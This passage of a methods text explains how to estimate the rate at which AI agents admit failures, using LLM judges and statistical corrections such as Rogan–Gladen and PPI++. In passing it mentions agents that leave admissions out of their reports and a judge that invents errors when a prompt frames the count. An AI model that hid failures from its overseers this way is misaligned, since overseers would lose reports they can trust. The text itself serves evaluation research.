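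Small errors in the false-flag rate matter most when acknowledgments are rare, a problem *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes for harmful online content. Suppose a researcher believes the chunked judge wrongly flags 10% of clean runs, when the true figure is 14%. With 40 positive runs, the corrected count is 43, only slightly too high. With 4 positive runs, it is about 9, more than twice the true number.

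Recall must also be measured for the same unit as the count. A judge that detects 60% of mentions will flag 84% of runs with two mentions, if it detects each one independently. If 40 such runs exist and the judge makes no false flags, it will flag about 34. Dividing that count by 0.84 gives about 40, but dividing it by 0.6, the recall for mentions, gives about 56. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues had measured recall for recurring patterns but wanted to correct a rate for conversations. They present the results only as rough illustrations.

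### Why error rates from one agent do not fit another

Measuring error rates takes a lot of labelling, but the results often can't be reused for new runs, because recall and specificity often change between sets of agents' transcripts. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if acknowledgments are more common in the new runs than in the labelled ones, provided that recall and specificity stay the same.

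Agents word their admissions differently, so a judge's error rates on one agent may not hold for another. Suppose agent A admits failures plainly in 40% of its runs, and a judge finds 80% of these. Agent B admits failures in 50% of its runs, but so indirectly that the judge finds only half. For both agents, the judge also wrongly flags 3% of the runs that contain no admission. It will flag about 34% of A's runs and 27% of B's. A researcher who corrects both figures with the error rates measured on A will get 40% for A and 31% for B, even though B admits failure more often.

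Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Judges marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Fiedler used the divisor above, recall + specificity − 1, to measure how well the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the value was similar for the two models in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67), but in biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. One comparison that used shared error rates produced a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

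Differences in transcript length can also distort comparisons, making an agent that writes longer logs appear much more willing to admit failure. The hypothetical judge wrongly flags 14% of clean runs with 30 chunks. At the same error rate per chunk, it would wrongly flag 39% of clean runs with 100 chunks. If 40% of the longer runs contain an acknowledgment and recall stays at 90%, correcting their count with the error rates for short runs gives an estimate of 60%.

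Using a single recall figure for all agents is especially risky with report-only coding, because recall depends on what each agent puts in its report. A coder might find 90% of the admissions made by an agent that repeats them all in its report, but only 10% of those made by an agent that leaves most of them in its log. Using one figure for both would hide this difference in disclosure, which a researcher may want to measure.

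Changing the judge also requires new measurements. Mohl and colleagues estimated that, on the same test transcripts, GPT-5.4 detected 93% of the tasks that were vulnerable to guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 44%. Sonnet had detected 98% on the transcripts used to develop the scanner, which came from a partly different set of benchmarks. These figures rest on only 19 confirmed cases in the test set and 10 in the development set, but the drop is large enough to make reusing an earlier measurement risky. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole scanner whenever its model changes.

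A small change to the prompt can change what a judge reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives the example of a passage with four language errors. GPT-4o reported one error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt suggested six, it reported six, five of which it had invented. Current judges may be less affected by such suggestions, but researchers should still measure error rates with the exact prompt used for the study.

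The safest approach is to label a random sample of runs from every agent in the comparison. Convenient examples, such as short logs or obvious admissions, aren't enough because judges may make different mistakes on other runs. Labels for each agent let the researcher check whether the judge's error rates are similar across agents. Fiedler recommends calculating the difference in recall + specificity − 1 between the models, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to share error rates across models, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, especially if the sample is small.

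These labels also allow a different correction called PPI++, which starts with the rate of acknowledgments in the hand-labelled runs and adjusts it for the difference between the judge's flag rate in all runs and in the labelled ones. For example, if 44% of the labelled runs contain an acknowledgment, and the judge flags 32% of those runs but 28% of all runs, a full adjustment gives 40%. PPI++ normally applies only part of the adjustment, choosing the share that makes the estimate most precise. In Fiedler's simulations, it was more dependable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when judges were poor. When the judge's accuracy differed greatly between two models, correcting both models' counts with the same error rates gave a worse comparison than using the uncorrected counts.
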